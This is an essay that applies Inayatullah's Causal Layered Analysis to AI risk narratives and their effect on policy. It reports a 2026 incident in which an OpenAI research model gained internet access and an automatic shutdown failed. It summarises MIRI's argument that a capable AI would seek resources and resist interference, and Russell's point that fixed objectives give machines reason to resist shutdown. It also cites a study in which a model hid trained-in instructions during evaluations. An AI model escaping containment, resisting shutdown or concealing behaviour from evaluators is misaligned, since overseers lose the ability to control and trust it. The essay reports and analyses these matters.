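# The narratives beneath AI risk debates and their effect on policy options

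## The four-layer method and how a story could limit policy

Debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) concern technical questions, such as whether engineers can keep a very capable system under human control, and political ones, such as who may order a halt to its development. Participants also bring different stories about what technology is. They may describe AI as a force that advances human progress, a threat that may end humanity, a dangerous power that humans can govern if they stay in control, or an ordinary tool whose makers and users must answer for it. How much these stories matter is an open question. On the stronger view, a widely shared story about AI limits which laws and rules officials will even consider. On the weaker view, officials only use stories to defend policies they would have chosen anyway.

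Futures studies, the academic field that examines how people imagine and prepare for the future, has a method for analyzing such arguments. The political scientist Sohail Inayatullah published it in the journal *Futures* as *Causal Layered Analysis* (1998). An analyst reads an issue at four levels, from the headlines down to the old stories that make the headlines compelling, and then works back up to look for policies that nobody was considering at the start.

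### Where the method comes from

Inayatullah sorts futures research into three overlapping kinds. Empirical researchers predict, interpretive researchers compare the meanings people give to the data, and critical researchers ask how the categories in the data arose and who gains from them. His method belongs mainly to the critical kind. A critical researcher reading a population forecast asks why the forecasters count "population" rather than community, or why birth rates worry them more than levels of consumption.

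This way of questioning comes from poststructuralism, a philosophical movement based on the idea that language helps create social reality as well as describe it. Inayatullah took his working questions from the French philosopher Michel Foucault and others. Whose knowledge does a text favour, and whom does it leave out? Which ways of talking about the issue won out in the past? Which imagined future would make present arrangements look strange?

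Inayatullah drew the idea of depth from three other thinkers. The futurist Rick Slaughter had divided futures studies into levels. Inayatullah heard him speak at a conference in Budapest in 1990 and saw the typology as a possible method. The Indian philosopher P. R. Sarkar, drawing on Tantra, described the mind as a series of layers. Oswald Spengler, the German theorist of history, thought accounts of reality should be judged as deep or shallow rather than true or false. Spengler's approach has a drawback, because a method that sorts readings by depth has no step for finding out which are wrong.

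### The four layers

Inayatullah's running example is population growth. For each of his layers, the table shows how that example looks, where that kind of talk usually appears, and who seems responsible for acting.

| Layer | What the analyst finds there | Population growth | Usual home | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litany | Trends, statistics and incidents, often exaggerated and seemingly unconnected | "Overpopulation" | The news | Governments or corporations |
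| Systemic | Economic, political, cultural and historical causes | Rising birth rates, too little family planning | Policy institutes, opinion pages | Partnerships between groups |
| Worldview | Assumptions that make some causes seem obvious | Ideas about the family, women's lack of power | Fringe journals | Citizens and voluntary associations |
| Myth | Deep stories and metaphors with emotional force | People as a community, or as a creative resource | Art, the visions of mystics | Leaders or artists |

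"Myth" here does not mean a falsehood. A true account can rest on a myth in this sense, and so can a false one.

A 1993 workshop in Thailand applied the four layers to Bangkok's traffic. At the litany layer, participants saw jams and pollution, and the remedy was to hire transport consultants. At the systemic layer, they saw too few roads, so the remedy was to build more and for people to get mobile phones in the meantime. At the worldview layer, they discussed Thailand's model of industrial growth and the belief, which they traced to colonialism, that the big city is better and rural people are backward. The remedy there was to decentralise the economy so that people would not feel they had to leave home. At the myth layer, they looked for new images of what it means to be Thai, built on local self-reliance and farming. The method is meant to bring out options such as rural development,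 which someone comparing road plans at the systemic layer would never propose as an answer to traffic jams.

After working down through the layers, the analyst works back up, starting from a different metaphor and asking which worldview, institutions and finally headlines would go with it. Inayatullah insists on this second step because without it an analyst ends up with "better categories and not wiser policies". Staff at Southern Cross University in Australia, for example, were worried about falling enrolment. They contrasted the university as a prison with the university as a garden of knowledge, and used the garden to imagine the institution they wanted.

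### Earlier uses on AI

Inayatullah was interested in AI before the 1998 paper, having published an article on the rights of robots with Phil McNally in 1988. Milojević and Inayatullah (2026), in *Love, Power, and Spirit*, apply the four layers to AI. They place data extraction, digital exclusion and insecure work in the litany, and late-stage capitalism with its Western and male-dominated institutions in the systemic layer. The worldview layer contains a faith in linear progress and the picture of AI as a neutral tool, and in the myth layer AI is a "Surveillance Monster" or a "Bureaucratic Assistant". They then write a second column for a transformed world, in which AI becomes a "Partner in Evolution" and countries share a digital commons under global rules for equity. They focus on exclusion and the relationship between people and machines, and say little about catastrophic loss of control.

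Farrow (2019), in *To Augment Human Capacity*, had earlier applied the method to the evolution of AI, whose origins she linked to a human drive to extend mental and physical powers and to seek advantage. *The itching back of a cyborg* (Dufva and Slotte Dufva, 2020) demonstrates the method more fully. It begins with the computer scientist Andrew Ng's slogan that AI is the new electricity. Dufva and Slotte Dufva find a simple system beneath the slogan, in which technical progress yields new applications, these make industries more competitive, and everybody gains. The system makes sense only to people who expect economic growth to continue under present-day capitalism, and that expectation rests on the myth of the panacea, the cure for everything. They then rebuild the layers from two other myths. One is the "eternal cyborg", a human whom technology extends without limit, though they concede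 that this myth keeps the belief in progress. The other is an ecosystem in which AI is one inhabitant among many and humans are no longer at the top. They offer both as illustrations of the process, not as answers.

Few published works apply the four-layer method to AI risk. In that debate, the layers serve to organise and compare arguments, and how neatly an argument fits a layer is not evidence of how influential it is.

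### One incident at four layers

On 20 September 2026, a research model at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, gained limited internet access when it should have been offline. Later that month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and it resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, sets out the resulting precautions.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reported a dramatic litany. A monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown did not happen, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. The article also listed other incidents from that summer one after another, much as Inayatullah says the news presents things. A reader who stops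 at this layer will want the broken parts fixed, and OpenAI did fix them. It barred internet access during frontier training, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported, and built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

At the systemic layer, the analyst asks why the parts were weak. In *OpenAI Pauses Training Again Due to Escaped AI*, the security commentator Rosenquist (2026) blamed companies that are technically brilliant but inexperienced in cybersecurity. 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026), a Chinese news report that drew on Bloomberg, gave a more specific cause. OpenAI had kept connections to some outside services for measurement, logging and authentication, and when it set its own AI agents to look for holes, they found weaknesses in almost all of these services. The analyst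 also considers law and competition. TechSpot reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had backed a call from the head of its rival Anthropic to slow development, and that this had helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

The remedies at this layer are rules and institutions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). It draws on aviation and nuclear power, where operators must argue from evidence that a system is safe. In a policy statement, OpenAI also promised to work with other laboratories on shared standards and to press for international agreement on when development should slow or stop.

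From the worldview layer down, the analyst is interpreting, and another analyst could reasonably disagree. All the repairs so far, and most of the rules, are based on the assumptions that frontier training will resume and that a private company is fit to decide when. TechSpot reported that work would restart once OpenAI had validated its own fixes and finished further testing. Anyone who rejects these assumptions will want an outside body that can refuse permission, or an end to such training. But OpenAI accepts in its policy statement that safety might require slower progress in capabilities, which complicates this reading.

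At the myth layer, the word "escaped" evokes a captive that has got out. iMEdD Lab, a journalism site, connects such language with stories from Prometheus to Frankenstein and *Terminator*, and with what the political theorist Langdon Winner called "autonomous technology" in the 1970s, a mistaken belief that machines pursue their own purposes without human direction. Reuters, in its summary in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), instead wrote that the model "used a configuration error" to get online, which evokes a mistake in the settings. People who picture a captive will think of a stronger cage or a quicker way to kill the creature, or may wish that nobody had made it.

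If the analyst replaces the captive with a chemical plant that has leaked and works back up through the layers, the matching worldview is that neighbours are entitled to a say in how a hazardous firm runs its business. The institutions would be independent accident investigators and compulsory incident reports, and the litany would be yearly incident rates. None of these ideas is unusual, and OpenAI's own comparison with aviation goes part of the way towards them, but a reader who starts from the kill switch is unlikely to arrive at them.

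### Frame, narrative, worldview and myth

Writers on this subject often use these four words interchangeably, which makes it hard to tell what a given piece of evidence is about.

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some features over others. "Escaped containment" and "used a configuration error" are two frames for one event. A narrative has a plot, with characters, a chain of causes and an ending that events lead to. One narrative is "companies are racing ahead of their own safeguards, each escape is worse than the last, and one day nobody will be able to press the button". Another is "a company found a fault, stopped work, repaired it and carried on". A speaker can use a frame without telling either story, and people who tell different stories could agree on the facts of the September incident.

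A worldview is a set of assumptions about technology, markets, the state and human nature that its holders seldom state in full. It determines which narrative sounds like common sense to them. A myth is the old story or image that gives the worldview its emotional pull. For example, the story of Frankenstein gives emotional pull to the belief that makers lose control of what they make.

This difference affects what researchers can test. An experimenter can change a frame by rewriting one sentence, show the two versions to two randomly chosen groups, and measure the framing effect, which is the change in opinion or choice that the frame causes relative to the comparison group. The same method works for a short narrative, though it takes more text. But an experimenter can't give a volunteer a new worldview in an afternoon, so the two deepest layers are the hardest to test.

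### From story to policy, link by link

Inayatullah's method assumes that how people frame a problem changes both the solution and who is responsible for change. Framing has this effect through several steps, and a report on AI and work that the European Commission commissioned in 2019 gives a good example of each. Dufva and Slotte Dufva quote the report at length.

1. The teller picks out one condition as the problem. In the Commission's report the danger is that companies, workers and whole societies become less competitive, less employable and less relevant.
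2. The teller names a cause. Here it is resistance to change, together with a history of badly managed transitions.
3. Naming a cause assigns responsibility. Technology will advance whatever anyone does, so the duty to adapt falls on governments and workers.
4. Some remedies now fit the story and others look absurd. The report's author could discuss a universal basic income, which is hardly a timid idea. Attempts to "resist, slow down or stop" AI, on the other hand, would only raise the cost of adapting.
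5. Voters and officials who accept the story back the remedies that fit it, and spend no time on the rest.

The fourth link contributes most to ruling out a slowdown. Within this story, nobody has to argue against a slowdown on its merits, because the teller has already counted it among the causes of the trouble. If stories do limit policy, it is probably because they lead people to dismiss proposals before weighing their drawbacks.

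Each link can also fail. A person may accept the story but draw a different conclusion from it. The story of the escaped captive suits both an engineer who wants better containment and a campaigner who wants to end frontier training, who will vote differently. A person may also accept both the story and the remedy but not care much about the issue, because salience, the importance people give an issue compared with others, is separate from their opinion about it.

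Whether the last link holds depends on what counts as treating a proposal seriously. The term for this here is policy plausibility, and it has four measures. Support is the share of people who favour a proposal when polled on it alone. Choice is how it fares when people must pick between it and a named alternative. Attention is the time legislators, officials and journalists give it in bills, hearings and coverage. Adoption means a government or company puts it into force.

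A policy can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A ban may win a large majority in a poll but lose badly when respondents can choose a licensing scheme instead, or it may win both times and never be considered by policymakers. OpenAI adopted offline training by its own decision and didn't need public support. Adoption is the most important measure, but it is also the hardest to trace to a story, because lobbying, budgets, elections and accidents also affect it.

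### What the method cannot establish

Despite the word "causal" in its name, the method does not establish causation. An analyst can show that a policy document makes sense in light of a certain myth. To show that the myth helped produce the policy, the analyst would need to know what officials would have done without it, which cannot be learned from close reading.

*Duck, You Sucker! Causal Layered Analysis and Philosophy of Science* (2020), a sympathetic essay on a University of Turku blog, raises the question of whether explanations at the systemic layer count as evidence for an account of the worldview beneath, or whether the analyst must already have the worldview in place before any systemic explanation is possible. If the second is right, the evidence for a deep layer depends on having assumed it. *An Integral extension of causal layered analysis* (2008), which compares the method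 with Ken Wilber's theory of developmental levels, likewise describes the existence of different levels of reality as the method's central assumption. Finding four layers in a debate therefore does not confirm that assumption.

Inayatullah claims less for the method than some of his readers do. He warns that it does not forecast, and that users can spend so long questioning a problem that they never design a policy. He writes that answers are "neither right nor wrong", and that arguing over which idea belongs in which layer defeats the purpose. That advice is sensible for a workshop but a handicap for research. One analyst could file OpenAI's safety cases under the systemic layer, as a new procedure, while a colleague files them under worldview, because they shift the burden of proof onto the developer, and the method gives them no way to settle the disagreement. *Love, Power, and Spirit*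 has the same weakness where Milojević and Inayatullah assert that metaphors shape how people develop, use and govern technologies. Their evidence is metaphors that workshop participants produced, and they report no comparison with people who used other metaphors. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a study of manifesto-style texts about AI risk, concludes more cautiously that these narratives have the "potential" to narrow the space for other approaches to governance.

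Timing can rule out some causal claims. The failed shutdown of September 2026 cannot have given lawmakers the idea of a legal kill switch, because they were already working on one in August. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office and dated 10 August, describes members of the US Congress stepping up their efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Earlier incidents or the older stories about machines that refuse to stop may have prompted them.

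Interests may also produce both the story and the policy, as Inayatullah's least successful case suggests. When he took senior managers at Southern Cross University through the four layers to discuss a cut in government funding, they found it nearly impossible to think outside the language of administration and money. He says this was because the jobs of everyone in the room depended on that language. Someone who read only the minutes might conclude that a worldview had limited the managers' options, when their financial interests may have done so. The same doubt applies to a company that describes AI as unstoppable progress and also sells it. Randomised experiments can remove that doubt for ordinary readers, since chance decides who reads which story, but not for the company.

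## What close reading shows: the progress and apocalypse narratives

In the progress narrative, AI continues human advancement, so the main danger is delay. In the apocalypse narrative, AI may kill everyone or permanently take power away from humanity, so survival comes before other aims. The two groups attack each other in public, but both expect machine intelligence to build on itself and grow very fast. Analyzing their main texts layer by layer helps to identify where their views diverge and which policies each group stops taking seriously as a result.

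### Progress

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) lists problems that he says people solved by inventing technology, such as starvation with the Green Revolution and darkness with electric light. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of the value it produces, while society gets the rest. That figure is an average, so it can't show whether a particular technology does more good than harm. Andreessen's list also leaves out harmful inventions such as leaded petrol and asbestos.

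At the systemic layer, Andreessen argues by elimination that growth must come from technology. Economies can grow by adding people, using more natural resources or improving technology, but developed countries are losing population and resources are limited. In his account, markets sustain technological growth because falling prices leave people with money to spend, and their spending pays for the next round of invention. AI speeds up this cycle because every invention needs intelligence.

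He applies similar reasoning to jobs. Under the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, even a person who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others. Andreessen concludes that people will have work however good machines become. His firm, a16z, was still making this case in May 2026, when it dismissed talk of an AI "job apocalypse". Fortune (2026) contrasted this with a Stanford finding that employment had fallen by 16%, in relative terms, among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The firm replied that the same researchers had found more entry-level jobs where AI assists workers. The economist Anton Korinek rejects the historical comparison, arguing that if companies build artificial general intelligence, workers should not expect the rewards that the Industrial Revolution eventually brought them.

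The underlying worldview is that growth is good, markets find the best route to it, and anyone who slows it does harm. Andreessen takes the harm literally, calling deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder" if someone held the technology back. By this reasoning, a regulator is responsible for every patient who dies during a safety review, but Andreessen doesn't count the people whom haste might kill. His one historical argument is that excessive caution stopped the West from building nuclear power on a large scale, which he considers perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. Caution can do harm, but a reader could accept that without accepting the rest of his worldview.

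Mostly, though, he diagnoses his opponents. He describes "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management" as names for a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation, and says people who fall for it suffer from resentment and need help. That June, he had called fear of AI a "moral panic" in an essay. Fortune (2023) covered the essay and noted that AI is central to many of the start-ups he invests in. Anyone who accepts his diagnosis has no reason to read a proposal for a pause, because they would assume that only demoralised people would write one.

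At the myth layer, Andreessen presents Prometheus, the Titan who stole fire from the gods and gave it to people, as a nightmare, together with Frankenstein, Oppenheimer and the Terminator. In the Greek story, the gods punish Prometheus for the theft. Andreessen wants the fire without the punishment, and writes that lightning "works for us".

He adopts the myth of the frontier for himself. The physical frontier on Earth has closed, he writes, but the technological one is "wide open", and he wants to explore and claim it. Among his "patron saints" is Frederick Jackson Turner, the historian who argued in 1893 that the western frontier had formed the American character. Frontier stories treat the land as empty, although people already lived on the American frontier. In these stories, the first to arrive owns the land and the law comes later, so regulation looks premature almost by definition.

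The progress narrative has its own catastrophe. Andreessen writes that societies, like sharks, "grow or die". He expects stagnation to lead to infighting, collapse and finally death, so he too asks readers to act before it is too late.

### The race argument

The race argument, that a rival will win if we slow down, is the national version of the progress narrative. Andreessen touches on it when he warns that technologically weak democracies lose to autocratic rivals. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) starts from it. The plan's litany includes the claim that American electricity supply has stagnated since the 1970s while China built out its grid. At the systemic layer, the plan holds that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. The introduction compares this contest with the space race, and in his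 preface President Trump writes of "a new frontier of scientific discovery".

The story changes when it becomes a national race. For Andreessen, markets benefit everyone who takes part, and technology is an open society that anyone with a cheap laptop can join. A race has one winner, and Trump's preface calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance. The national version also gives the state a larger role than someone who knew only the manifesto would have predicted. Andreessen lists central planning among his enemies, while the White House proposes tighter controls on chip exports, federal land for data centres and packages of American technology that government agencies would help sell to allies.

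*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a much stronger form of the argument, which it calls the dominance doctrine. The doctrine has three steps.

1. Once AI can do most AI research, progress speeds up so much that a small lead keeps growing.
2. The leader turns that lead into new weapons and defences, possibly including a defence against nuclear missiles.
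3. It can then disarm its rivals at little cost to itself, or threaten to, and stop their AI programmes.

Amadori and colleagues quote the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive. They also quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that a temporary lead might become a "durable advantage". The White House's version doesn't depend on either claim, because it concerns more ordinary benefits in standards, markets and military power.

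According to The Hill, outside observers generally thought that the administration was not exaggerating the race or the importance of winning it. But the existence of a rival does not determine how to respond. As Amadori and colleagues point out, the dominance doctrine assumes that the winner can control what it has built. People who reject that assumption can accept almost everything else in the argument and still conclude that nobody should finish the race.

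### Apocalypse

The best-known statement of the apocalypse narrative is a single sentence calling for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced it on 30 May 2023. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most prominent scientists, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

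This sentence is pure litany, with a danger and two comparisons but no cause, culprit or remedy. That is probably why people who build such systems could sign it beside people who want them to stop. Its organisers wrote in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that it can be hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. The announcement on the forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of moving the subject further into the "overton window", the range of ideas people will consider. That September, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) report, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning to the European Parliament. Her speech counts as attention on the measures of policy plausibility. She could repeat the sentence without backing any particular law because it does not propose one.

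The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, fills in the causes. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) goes roughly as follows.

1. AI progress will not stop at human level. The program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to beating every human in three days.
2. An AI that can finish long and difficult tasks has to pursue goals persistently and work around obstacles, as a chess program does.
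3. Developers can't reliably choose those goals, because they train a system and see what emerges. Evolution selected human ancestors for reproduction and ended up with people who like sweets.
4. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no interference. Humans use resources and might interfere.
5. A system much more capable than humans would win, and its makers would get no second attempt.

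MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, and his colleague Nate Soares presented the argument to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe one possible route to extinction and call for an immediate halt.

Critics attack the fourth step in particular. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) objects to an earlier version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, seeing no reason why software built to pursue a fixed goal would invent the idea of domination and make it its ultimate purpose. MIRI would answer that such software could seek domination as a means to its goal, just as a chess program takes pieces because this helps it win, without hating its opponent. If MIRI is right, Grba's objection fails, but it remains uncertain whether training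 produces systems with such persistent goals.

MIRI also answers the argument from comparative advantage. It argues that trade protects the weaker party only while the stronger one gains more from trading than from taking over. Its example is that once people had cars, they turned surplus horses into glue instead of continuing to trade with them. So Andreessen and MIRI use the same economics but disagree about whether AI will remain something people own and use or become a party with its own aims.

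At the worldview layer, the disagreement is about who is in charge. Andreessen believes that humans will always be "the masters of technology". MIRI writes that whoever builds an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than humans, won't control it, because "the ASI has you". These assumptions lead people to opposite conclusions from the fact that the inner workings of the most advanced AI systems are, in the White House's words, "poorly understood". The White House worries that this makes the systems hard to use in defence, so it proposes research that would let the armed forces use them more fully. MIRI thinks the lack of understanding is a reason to stop building them.

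Three old stories fit the apocalypse narrative. In Hesiod's poems, Pandora opens a jar and releases evils that nobody can put back. Zeus sends her as punishment for the theft of fire, which is the half of the story that the progress narrative uses. In the Flood, only Noah's family heeds the warning, and nearly everyone dies. The Last Judgement settles everyone's fate in a single event, much as MIRI expects the first superintelligence to do.

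The analyst has to supply these stories, however, because MIRI uses none of them. It compares AI to a tiger that has learned not to eat its trainer, or to the owner of a building site who never thinks about the crabgrass. It mentions demons and careless wishes only as "literary tropes" that illustrate two technical problems. The biblical stories also fit loosely, since Noah's family survives and no treaty can cancel the Last Judgement. The book of Jonah is a better match, because MIRI publishes its forecast in the hope of proving it wrong. In Jonah, a prophet announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, but the people change their ways and the city survives.

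### The policies each story rules in and out

| Narrative | Policies it favours | Policies it makes look foolish |
|---|---|---|
| Progress (Andreessen) | Free markets, faster AI development, abundant nuclear power | Pauses, precautionary rules, a universal basic income |
| Race argument (White House) | Repeal of rules that slow AI, quick permits for data centres, chip export controls | Slowing down alone, strict state laws, international codes open to Chinese influence |
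| Apocalypse (MIRI) | A worldwide ban on superintelligence, an "off switch", tracking of AI hardware | Waiting to see, winning the race, oversight by one country and a few allies |

The table makes the stories look stricter than they are. The White House wants the Pentagon's research agency to develop ways of understanding and controlling AI systems, and wants a government centre to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks. It would also require federally funded institutions to use DNA suppliers that screen orders and customers for possible misuse, and would enforce the rule instead of trusting voluntary promises. Andreessen puts "risk management" on his list of enemy slogans, yet a government that wants to move fast on AI is pursuing quite a lot of it. None of these measures requires an American company to stop or delay training a model. The race argument seems to rule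 out slowing down, but it leaves room for safety work that doesn't affect the pace.

However, some of the plan's proposals may have come from public comments rather than from the narrative. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the plan included many of the recommendations from more than 10,000 responses to a public request for information.

The apocalypse narrative is stricter, but its supporters differ. Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* that anything short of an effective treaty to shut AI down would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* takes this to mean he sees no point in safety testing or in research into how models work. MIRI is more accommodating. Its proposed off switch is the monitoring, legal powers and chain of command that governments would need to shut down advanced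 AI projects. Since these would also help in smaller emergencies, such as a flood of misinformation from automated accounts, MIRI hopes that people who would not back a ban will support them.

Two of the institute's researchers, Barnett and Scher (2025), also compare several futures in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, including one with light regulation much like today's and one in which countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage. They conclude that every future except a halt carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. A reader may doubt their estimates, but the researchers did not dismiss the other options unexamined, which may be the main way a story limits policy.

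### Three manifestos and a claim about determinism

Scholars who study how societies picture technology often use the term "sociotechnical imaginary". Sheila Jasanoff, who developed it, defines imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures", which people believe science and technology can bring about. An imaginary covers much of what the four-layer method assigns to worldview and myth, but institutions have to sustain it, so the Action Plan qualifies more easily than an investor's manifesto. A narrative of extinction fits the definition poorly because the future it describes is not desirable.

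In *The Stories We Govern By*, Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev use the concept to compare three groups, with one text for each. MIRI's *The Problem* represents people worried about extinction, and Andreessen's manifesto represents accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents the present-harm account, the view that AI's main dangers are current harms caused by unequal power. They analyze each text using the same questions, which cover four dimensions.

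| Dimension | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Survival first, with catastrophe likely | Abundance through endless growth | Technology that serves marginalised communities, or that they refuse |
| Social order and values | Safety, and distrust of AI laboratories | Markets, merit and ambition | Care, shared authorship and redistribution |
| Science and technology | Powerful, and soon out of human hands | The answer to every material problem | Political, and properly led by community needs |
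| Determinism and agency | Extinction unless states act together | Prosperity through free markets and no other way | Deeper inequality unless communities gain power |

Their main claim, which concerns the last row, is that each group treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its own remedy. They argue that this could narrow the options governments consider. They would rather governments ran pilot schemes, recorded the harms AI causes, compensated the victims and revised the rules as evidence comes in.

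The word "determinism" is misleading here. A determinist about technology ordinarily thinks people can't change where it is going, but these writers from both sides say the future is still open. MIRI states in the heading of its last chapter that an aggressive enough policy response can avert catastrophe. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, told the US Senate that the institute still hoped the problem of giving AI the right goals was solvable in principle, perhaps over several generations. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book says it is not too late to change course. Andreessen ends by quoting the physicist David Deutsch, who says that the future is "open, not predetermined".

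Oldenburg and Papyshev are aware of some of this and answer that determinism survives in a conditional form, as a fixed outcome that only one intervention can prevent. But much policy advice has that form. An engineer who reports that a bridge will collapse unless somebody replaces the cables is not a fatalist, even if she thinks that paint and speed limits won't help, and she may be right. Close reading can support the more modest claim that MIRI and Andreessen leave very few remedies available by the end of their texts. DAIR leaves more, since communities may redesign a system, refuse it or do the research themselves.

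The choice of texts also affects the findings. Oldenburg and Papyshev call their study a snapshot, and they chose manifestos, which people write to rally supporters. They would have found a government programme of safety research if they had used the Action Plan to represent accelerationists, and no remedy if they had used the 2023 statement for the extinction group. Sorting people into camps is also difficult. Bareis and colleagues write that Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped bring the extinction-risk agenda to the centre of US policymaking, yet "existential risk" comes first on Andreessen's list of enemy slogans.

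The argument is weakest where it moves from texts to government policy. Oldenburg and Papyshev find determinist assumptions in the policies of the European Union, Britain, the United States, Brazil, Russia and China. They count the EU's AI Act as determinist because it sorts uses of AI into risk categories in advance, and a 2023 American executive order because it set a threshold of computing power above which stricter rules applied. If all these policies share the same assumption, it can't explain why the EU regulates while the United States deregulates. They also describe the UK's AI Security Institute as working on catastrophic risks and present harms together, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the narratives crowd each other out.

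They also did not observe anyone making a decision. They acknowledge that they do not know how these ideas reach policymakers, whether through lobbying, the media or something else, and they suggest that others interview the people involved. Their study therefore supports the claim that influential authors write as though few options exist, but it does not show that any official had fewer options as a result.

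Oldenburg and Papyshev's own proposal, learning from harm, depends on early harms being small enough to survive, a factual question on which they differ from MIRI. They point to nuclear regulators, who revised their rules after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, and note that most AI failures so far have been visible and correctable. MIRI replies that many of the problems with superintelligence do not show up in weaker systems, so people could draw the wrong lessons from years of small accidents. Oldenburg and Papyshev leave open whether the nuclear comparison holds.

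### Whether "apocalyptic" is a criticism

Critics who call extinction warnings apocalyptic usually mean it as an insult. The scholar of religion Robert Geraci used the term more carefully in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), which compares ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses with popular science books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The ancient writers felt out of place in a corrupt world, expected God to end it, and looked forward to a new one in which the faithful would have purified bodies. Geraci argued that Moravec and Kurzweil similarly resent the limits of the body, expect intelligent machines to transform the world, and look forward to living on as minds inside computers. He also thought such promises helped researchers win prestige and money.

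Moravec and Kurzweil are optimists, so the thesis applies to the progress narrative at least as well as to its rival. Andreessen cites Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and lists him among the "patron saints". He says he has come to bring "the good news", and he begins many paragraphs with "We believe", as in a creed. MIRI's prose is dry by comparison. The two narratives also share some history. MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and its founders wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. They later decided that such AI would probably kill everyone.

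The main objection to this kind of analysis is that a forecast can resemble a religious story and still be true. For example, people described nuclear war in the language of Revelation, but the warheads were real. To refute MIRI, a critic has to find a false step in its argument rather than list parallels with scripture. MIRI itself warns that people misjudge AI when they match it to something familiar instead of examining it on its own terms.

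Critics can reply that they are explaining the forecast's appeal, not its truth. A story with an approaching end and a last chance to repent is easy to remember and hard to give up, so it may persuade people beyond what the evidence supports. Grba makes a similar argument, linking speculation about AI to magical thinking and fantasies of immortality, and repeats the old joke that the singularity is "the rapture of the geeks". Bareis and colleagues, who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and extinction, add that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are. A familiar plot can influence those judgments more when evidence can't settle the question.

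This reply is reasonable, but it covers less than critics tend to assume. Some of MIRI's premises can be tested now, even though its conclusion cannot. MIRI cites a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave a model secret instructions during training, and the model kept them hidden during evaluations. MIRI concedes that the model was bad at working out when to lie. Results like this can count for or against the forecast, regardless of how it sounds.

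The resemblance to religious prophecy could also make people doubt the forecast. Many have seen someone with a placard announcing that the end is near, and have ignored the warning. MIRI complains that extinction scenarios "can sound extreme and fantastical", and it thinks this leads people to underestimate the danger. So the resemblance might lead some listeners to believe the forecast too readily and others to dismiss it too readily. Only an experiment could show which effect is larger.

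## What close reading shows: the control and tool narratives

Andreessen and MIRI mostly write about what AI will do to humanity. The control and tool narratives are more about what people do with AI. They are easy to confuse because both put humans in charge. But people who hold the control narrative think humans could lose control of AI and must keep the means to direct and stop it, while people who hold the tool narrative think humans already control AI and should answer for how they use it.

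### Control, from Wiener to Russell

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He gave the control narrative its modern form in a 1960 article in *Science*. His litany was modest by today's standards, since his main example was a program that had learned to beat its author at draughts. At the systemic layer, he saw two causes of trouble. Machines work faster than people, so an operator may notice a mistake too late to stop it. A machine also pursues the purpose its makers give it, which may not be "the purpose which we really desire". Wiener imagined a machine that planned a war as though it were a game and won on points at the cost of the nation's survival.

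The computer scientist Stuart Russell built on Wiener's second point in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Engineers usually give a machine a fixed objective and judge it by how well it achieves that objective. Russell argues that this gives the machine a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. A robot told to fetch coffee, for example, can't do so once it is switched off. He would instead build machines that aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from how people behave.

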